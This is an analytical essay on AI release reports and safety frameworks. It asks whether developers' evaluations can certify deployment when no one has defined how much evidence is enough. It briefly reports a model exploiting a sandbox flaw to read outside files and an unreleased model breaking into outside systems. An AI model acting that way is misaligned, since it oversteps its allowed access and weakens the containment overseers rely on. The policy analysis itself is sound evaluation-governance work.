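# Can safety evaluations certify that an AI model is ready to deploy when no one has defined how much evidence is enough?

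## What is a safety evaluation report, and what would it mean for one to certify a model?

A release report is the document an AI developer publishes with a new model, giving the results of the model's safety tests and the developer's conclusion from them. Developers call these documents system cards, model cards or model reports. The tests, known as safety evaluations, measure what a model can do, tends to do or will do when someone pushes it, and the results inform a judgement about risk. Because the report comes out with the model, it almost always explains an approval, and that approval comes from the company that built the model.

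Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a typical recent safety evaluation report. Anthropic, a leading AI company, published it on September 1, 2026. It is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas: the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's safety framework, cyberattacks, everyday harmful requests, the model's conduct when it acts on a computer by itself, alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), the model's own welfare, and general capabilities. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk; Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

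The approval itself is brief. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company holds this judgement "with some uncertainty" and says in the same sentence that it is "deploying Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards" as the previous version. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 states the approval more directly: "Informed by the testing described here, we have deployed Claude Opus 4.5". Neither sentence specifies a test result that would have prevented deployment.

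Safety evaluation reports developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a standard description of a model. From 2023, developers published longer system cards, with more about danger and less about design. A 2025 newsletter post, *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, attributes the shift to competition, since companies that keep their architecture secret have less to describe. Developers also began publishing safety frameworks in the same period. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), in its December 2025 version, dates the first ones to September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework. Four more joined later, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published one. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which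 the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A release report now has to address whether the model has crossed a threshold, which early model cards did not have to do.

### The tests behind a report

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which testers run the same way on every model. Benchmarks are quick and allow comparison, but a score means little on its own. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three release reports from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. The researchers added human experts' scores and found that Gemini did better than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three, though the humans had taken a harder version of one of the six, a virology test. The answer format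 also affects what a score shows. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on that virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a real improvement that the published figure did not show.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully and adapt to what they find, rather than working through a fixed list. Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to work through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0, which shows how much the result depends on who is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System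 Card* (2026) reports tests with both a fixed set of hostile prompts and automated attackers that change tactics over a conversation. In the adaptive test, the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. This standard is severe, because if each attack had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would survive 100 of them only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100).

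External review, also called an audit, is an assessment of a model, or of a developer's safety reasoning, by a body outside the company. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, separately tested whether the model could automate AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's. Another outside tester caught the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the 5.2 models before their November release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says outside findings contribute to its risk ratings and launch decisions, so the reviewers'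 role is advisory.

### From a score to a release

Release reports tend to mix a measurement, a claim about the world and a decision. "The model scored 40%" is a measurement. "It cannot give serious help to an attacker" is a claim, and supporting it requires an argument that the test measures the relevant ability and that the testers elicited the model's full ability. "It may be released" is a decision, and it depends on how much risk is tolerable and for what benefit, which no test can determine.

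Anthropic's biology evaluations show that test scores, the claim drawn from them and the decision to release can be only loosely connected. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, which test whether a model can plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. Based on these and other scores, it cautiously concluded that the model "may cross" its threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons. It then released Fable 5.1 with the kind of safeguards it already used. Scoring above 0.80 did not block release, and two scores just below it would probably have led to the same safeguards, because Anthropic was already treating earlier models as if they had crossed that threshold.

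The claim about rare experts required more interpretation. In one exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop fungus. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the generalists', and Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. It still concluded that the model cannot replace scarce experts in weapons work, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. That may well be right, since defending a crop is a different task from designing a weapon. But a reader could accept every measurement and still reject this conclusion, and agreeing with it would not oblige them to support the model's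 release.

The decision also concerns more than the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos relaxes for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Whether "the model" is ready therefore depends on which safeguards it has and who can use it. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its announcement of the next version, that Fable's safeguards are what allow it to offer the model to all users. Deployment readiness means that the remaining risk of releasing a particular system, for a particular use and with particular safeguards, is acceptable.

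This explains how a company can find a model dangerous and release it the same day. OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework, strengthened its protections and released it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the company's finding that a successor met danger thresholds in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI released that model too. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the case for release depends on evidence about its safeguards. For Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, that evidence included more than 1,000 hours of testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across the board, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough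 for a general release", which implies a standard but doesn't state one. Similarly, OpenAI says it tests Astra without its outer safeguards to ensure that the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar", but the passage doesn't give a score that would fall short.

### What certification would require

Certification is a finding, by someone with the authority to make it, that a system meets a standard set in advance. Without that authority, the finding is only an opinion. The standard must come first because one written after the results can always be made to fit them. A developer's approval of its own model might rest on excellent evidence and still involve neither an authorized judge nor a standard.

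The standard here is a sufficiency criterion, which is a rule for what evidence would justify release and what would block it. The rule is fixed before the results are known. Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot could help with hacking and tests it on 200 hacking tasks. A complete criterion would have six parts.

- The quantity measured: the share of the 200 tasks that the chatbot completes with its safeguards switched on.
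- The limit: 50%.
- The confidence required: the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, must lie below the limit.
- The conditions of use: public access, with the same safeguards running.
- Who decides: a named safety board.
- What follows from failure: no release until a changed system passes a fresh test.

Suppose the chatbot completes 80 of the tasks, or 40%. The confidence interval runs from about 33% to 47%, so the chatbot passes. If the developer had set the limit at 30%, the same score would have blocked the release. With a limit of 45%, the third part of the rule would decide the outcome, because the score is below the limit but the interval crosses it. If the developer later switches off the safeguards for some customers, the pass no longer covers them. If a report gives only the 40% score and the decision to release, the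 reader can't tell which rule the developer applied, or whether the developer chose it after seeing the score.

Something close to the 45% case happened in November 2026, when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's own AI progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz compared that decision with a days-old METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The factor reached 2 or more in 32 of 100 reruns of the calculation. The estimate concerned a later internal model, which weakens it as evidence about Mythos 5.2, though Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close. Anthropic had stated a limit but not how confident it had to be that a model was below it. The estimate of 1.88 was below 2, but nobody could be confident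 that the true figure was. A day after the release, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

### Does an approval need a stated bar?

Some critics hold that an approval without a stated bar certifies nothing. Reed and colleagues checked the three reports they reviewed against a list of good reporting practices and found that none specified concretely what result would have disproved its conclusions about the model's capabilities. The sample is small and dates from 2025, but the researchers had picked reports that were among the most detailed of their time. Mowshowitz raises the same complaint about Anthropic's 2026 findings on biology and cyberattacks, asking what results would have changed the company's mind. The tests had no bearing on the decision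 if no result would have changed it, and if some would have, readers deserve to know how close the model came to them.

Others reply that experts can judge good evidence soundly without a numerical bar. In its framework, excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. The industry's own account, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), treats test results as evidence that experts must interpret in context, and accepts any method that rigorously links the evidence to the conclusion. A precise pass mark could also easily be wrong on some tests. For example, one of Anthropic's biology tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order, and Anthropic warns that the automatic grading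 may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not. Even thezvi, who describes these risk assessments as "a function of vibes", grants that they lead to good decisions most of the time.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. An expert panel can reach the right decision without a written rule, and the defenders have a fair case that it often does. But the critics are right that outsiders who see only the verdict can't check it and have to trust the panel. A written rule need not depend on a benchmark score. Anthropic's rating scale for red-teamers already has a top level for help that matches a world-leading expert, and the company reports that no expert has yet given any model that rating. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that two such ratings would trigger stronger safeguards, it would have had the core of a sufficiency criterion based entirely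 on expert judgement.

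## Which company rules and laws say how much evidence is enough?

Company rules and laws on when an AI model is too dangerous to release can specify the harm to prevent, the capability threshold at which a model could contribute to it, the safeguards a model needs past that threshold, and the evidence needed to decide whether the model can be released. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 are fairly specific about harms and capabilities but less specific about safeguards. They usually describe the required evidence with only an adjective, such as "strong", "sufficient" or "acceptable", and leave the company to decide what satisfies it.

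### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to strong arguments

Anthropic's framework used to come closer to saying how much evidence is enough. The first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each a package of safeguards for models of a given capability. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Under the policy's testing rules, testers were to use 1% of compute for elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and to leave a sixfold buffer of further scaling between the tested model and the danger level.

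Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. It replaced tests named in advance with a requirement to make the case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It explained that its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also lists where it fell short of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence anyway. Still, the number was precise enough for the company to notice that it had fallen short, which is much harder with "sufficiently far".

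Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", regardless of what other developers did. By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the one for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

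Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. It said in the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), that the science of evaluation can't yet provide "dispositive answers" about whether a model has passed a threshold. In biology, for example, the models pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those passes don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said that it had added the safeguards anyway.

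In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will be needed. It says a developer should make "a strong argument". If a model could help people with basic training make known weapons, the argument must show that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the model. If a model could replace rare weapons experts, the argument must also hold against well-funded teams. The policy describes the attackers quite specifically, but it doesn't define "significantly" or give a test that separates a strong argument from a weak one. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment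 may differ greatly from another's.

Strong arguments are also mostly a recommendation. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry should do, and it lists strong arguments under the industry column. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation on known weapons but doesn't guarantee it, and says it can't commit to the full set alone. Its own plan for those weapons instead requires safeguards to stay at least as robust as existing ones, including its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. An outsider with enough access could check whether the new safeguards meet that standard, but the check wouldn't show whether the old ones were good enough.

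Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer currently make the final decision on whether the company's own risk assessments are adequate. Anthropic says that third parties with authority over all the leading developers would probably be better judges, and it has started to seek outside review of its risk reports.

Anthropic has written a testable criterion elsewhere. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It set a deadline of January 1, 2027, and said it would judge success with a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on October 6. The comparison still required judgement about how to weigh a few serious jailbreaks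 against many minor ones, and Anthropic made that judgement itself. The company had chosen what to compare itself against before the results came in, but it didn't tie any release to meeting the goal.

### A threshold with numbers in it

Anthropic generally prefers words to numbers, and the main exception is its threshold for automated AI research. A developer can reach this threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to run at double its earlier pace, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

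Doubling the pace here means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled pace is an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

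Even with this much detail, Anthropic has had trouble applying the definition, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the wording in April 2026 because readers could take the original to mean productivity. It revised it again in July to exclude a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace stays steady.

The numbers did let an outsider dispute where the company stood, which would have been impossible with a term like "strong argument" because there would have been nothing to recalculate. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied 1.97. On the illustrative baseline above, that would be a gain of about 76 times in a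 year, against the 81 needed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

The word "expect" in the definition limits how far outsiders can check it. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the threshold to count as met, and in November the company relied on expectation. Allowing this makes sense because, as Zinner points out, the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmarks show it. But forecasts are harder to audit than results. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on the company's forecasts for future models, and Anthropic didn't say in the filing which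 models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

Crossing the threshold doesn't block a release either. It commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its AI development, and outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. Version 3.4 of the policy still appears to be the latest. In mid-November, Zinner found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than the August risk report.

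### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a Critical model, it must also meet that standard during development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and advises leadership on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

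*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, says the framework is more sensibly structured than before and takes better account of misaligned models inside the company. It mainly objects that the framework doesn't specify how much assurance is required. The framework calls for safeguards that sufficiently minimize risk, but that would be the right goal at any level of danger, so the phrase can't distinguish the safeguards a High model needs from those a Critical one needs. The critique also says the biology threshold doesn't specify whether a model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI lists kinds of evidence that could support a claim of safety, such as the results of attacks on the safeguards, but some of them may be enough, and it doesn't specify which.

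The framework also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later get it to do more. According to the critique, this is correct, but a release decision needs an upper bound. A developer could get one by adding a margin to the test results for what better testing might reveal. OpenAI set no such margin, and Anthropic had dropped its own the year before.

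In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". California's definition of a catastrophic risk contains the best-known figures in this legal material, 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. These figures set how bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic, but a developer still has to decide how many failed attacks on its safeguards would show that such an outcome is unlikely enough.

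OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules again. In July, one of its unreleased models had broken into outside systems during internal testing, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the AI-hosting company involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model was also nearing the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI considered its rules, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack by themselves. The new version does not appear to have come out by early December. On September 1, OpenAI was still citing the 2025 framework when it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*.

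Some of OpenAI's interim rules are much more exact than its rule for release. For example, if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, OpenAI halts the process that set it off. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it now requires safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its stricter standards. But at each stage it still asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access.

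### Google DeepMind and the wider field

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one of them if it speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is similar but specifies a factor of two. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. Once a model reaches such a level, a governance body inside the company must judge the safety case adequate before general release. According to the announcement of the third version, the aim is to reduce risks to "manageable levels".

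The same gap shows up across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every best practice found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

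Almost none of the companies stated a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a number for how much risk they would accept, such as a yearly chance of less than one in 100,000 that the model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. Most also didn't say at what capability they would stop development. The exact percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria and weights, and a careful company can have a vague framework. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite. But its finding on tolerance helps explain why the evidence is so poorly specified, because a company that hasn't decided how much risk it will accept can't work out how much testing would be enough.

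### When the bar depends on competitors

All three companies have clauses that tie their own requirements to what other developers do. In the most direct of these, OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so doesn't add to the overall risk. It promises to stay more protective than the other developer and to share information supporting that claim. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

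Anthropic's clauses mostly do the opposite, adding obligations when rivals are careful or far behind. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies in the more likely case, where some rivals are close behind and careless, though Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing. It also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

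The argument for such clauses is based on the total risk to society. If an attacker can already use a rival's unprotected model, withholding a similar one does little to stop the attack, and a careful company that pauses loses its influence over the field. Anthropic gave this as the reason for the 2026 rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier versions were never as binding as they looked, because they could be revised if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

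The drawback is that a release no longer has to clear a fixed level of safety. The same tests on the same model could justify release in March but not in January, because a rival launched something in February. If several companies reason this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the other developer slows this decline in standards, but a company can be safer than a reckless competitor and still be dangerous. Anthropic addresses part of this problem by promising to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

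### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU comes closest to requiring companies to define how much evidence is enough. Its AI Act obliges companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show compliance. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. For each major risk, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must explain how they will use these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. If they find the risk unacceptable, they may not go ahead.

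The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, improvements after testing, and safeguards that attackers get around. OpenAI's critic found this allowance missing. But the developer sets the tiers and the size of the margin, and the Code requires both to be "appropriate", so two companies could comply with very different margins.

Before releasing a model, signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and gives the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to a statement of what would prove the conclusion wrong, which Reed and colleagues looked for in public release reports and did not find. The public may get only a summary of the report sent to the AI Office.

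California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework describing, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they review whether safeguards are adequate before deployment. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

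California enforces the standard that each company writes for itself but doesn't set a minimum. Enforcement makes the companies' commitments more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague, since a developer can hardly violate a commitment to "appropriate" review. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written legal compliance documents separate from the frameworks that set out their wider ambitions.

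New York nearly set its own standard. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Courts, not the company, would have decided what was unreasonable, as they do in negligence cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

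### Proposals for approval before release

No U.S. federal law requires approval before a company releases a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a survey by the publication Transformer, compares three major proposals in Congress as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

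Approval by a regulator would provide the independent judge that certification needs, but not the standard, unless the regulator also wrote down what evidence it would accept. The same is true of the legislation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on the pace of AI development. According to Mathur's summary in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could stop a release, or even training, if they "deemed" the risks unacceptable.

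Amodei is more exact about time than about evidence. He recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anyone with access to Anthropic's records could check whether it waited that long, but the rule doesn't specify what the company has to learn about the model in that time.

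In September, OpenAI called for international standards that would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It later proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would first have to show that people can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. To track capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. That would put a number on the thresholds, but the industry would still have to agree on how much monitoring is enough.

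## How do release reports get from test results to a verdict?

The frameworks don't define "sufficient" evidence, so a developer writing a release report has to make its own argument for the verdict. Developers usually rely on a rule-out evaluation. Testers choose a task that any model with the dangerous ability should manage, decide how well such a model would do, and give the task to the new model. If the new model does worse than that, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability.

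Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines each threshold as the minimum set of capabilities that a model must have to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route, so in principle a developer can clear a model by finding one capability in the set that it lacks. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025 about exercises in which a model has to break into a flawed program. It argued that real systems are more complex and their owners update them quickly, so a model that can't solve the exercises is unlikely to be much use in a real attack. Zach Stein-Perlman quotes this argument in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, his June 2025 analysis of reports from three companies.

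The argument fails if a model could be dangerous without being able to do the task, for instance because its user has specialised software for that step. It also fails if the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability, or if they set the limit too high.

### What happens when models pass

A rule-out test gives strong evidence in only one direction. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability has a 95% chance of passing a test, a harmless model has a 10% chance, and the developer initially considers both equally likely. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 50% to about 5%. If models then improve in general and harmless ones pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance of danger only from 50% to about 51%.

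Developers call such a test saturated. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic described its version of LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory biology questions, as saturated and no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic didn't repeat the warning in its next report, on Claude 4, and simply said that the models were below the threshold.

By 2026 saturation was routine. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two tests it had used to assess High cyber capability and said it might retire two of its four tests for High biological capability. Losing a test this way removes an argument that the model is safe, but doesn't prove that it is dangerous. The developer can write a harder test, but must then set a new limit with less experience to base it on.

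### Unexplained verdicts in 2025

Stein-Perlman mainly complained that the companies reported strong results and then declared their models safe without connecting the two. OpenAI ran four biology tests on its o3 model. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI described as nearing saturation, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological weapons, and so had not yet reached its High threshold. It didn't explain why it judged o3 to be below that threshold, or what score would have met it.

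Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. That sounds like a finding from open-ended red-teaming, which the company mentioned but didn't describe. The only results it published came from six multiple-choice tests, so readers couldn't see the evidence that seems to have decided the verdict.

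For hacking, Anthropic named two groups of network exercises as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. In the first group, Claude Opus 4 solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones, while Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of them. The second group had three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, and Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 did generally better on all three. Anthropic still said that it had ruled out dangerous capabilities.

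None of this shows that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its verdict was right, even without a stated threshold, and that some of the companies' reasoning might be better than their published summaries. Separately, he thought weak elicitation was making the scores too low. He asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which would take little effort.

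### OpenAI's 2026 verdict on biology

OpenAI has since done much of what Stein-Perlman asked. In the biology chapter of its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives each test an "indicative threshold" and explains where the number came from. Four tests bear on the High level and four on the Critical level, which covers models that can help experts develop new threats or can carry out the whole process alone.

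| Test | Task | Indicative threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: virology troubleshooting | 322 questions on laboratory problems | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| High: ProtocolQA | 108 questions on errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| High: tacit knowledge | 60 questions on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| High: TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
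| Critical: AAV capsid | Predict how well variants of a viral shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Critical: SHP2 | Predict how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical: cell entry | Predict how well coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical: co-evolution | Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria and in its plasmids | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

The figures in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer, because Astra sometimes declines questions it could have answered. Where OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals, the table gives the better score. Three of the four High thresholds come from the 80th percentile of human experts, and the fourth comes from experts' most common answers.

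OpenAI notes that Astra is above the limit on three of the four High tests and concludes that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. Because Astra is below the limit on all four harder tests, OpenAI also concludes that the model "does not need to be treated as Critical". Readers can check both steps against the scores, which they couldn't do with the o3 verdict.

The card doesn't give a rule for combining the tests. Passing three of the four was enough for High, but OpenAI doesn't say whether passing two would have been. This matters because Astra passed only two on the raw scores, and it passed the tacit-knowledge test only if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI also doesn't say whether crossing a single Critical limit would have changed the second verdict.

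OpenAI also describes the Critical limits themselves as preliminary, and writes that setting one was "difficult" for three of the four tests. For those three it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline in one case. It expects to change the limits as it learns more. Revising them is reasonable for new tests, but the biology chapter doesn't say whether the company set the limits before it saw Astra's scores.

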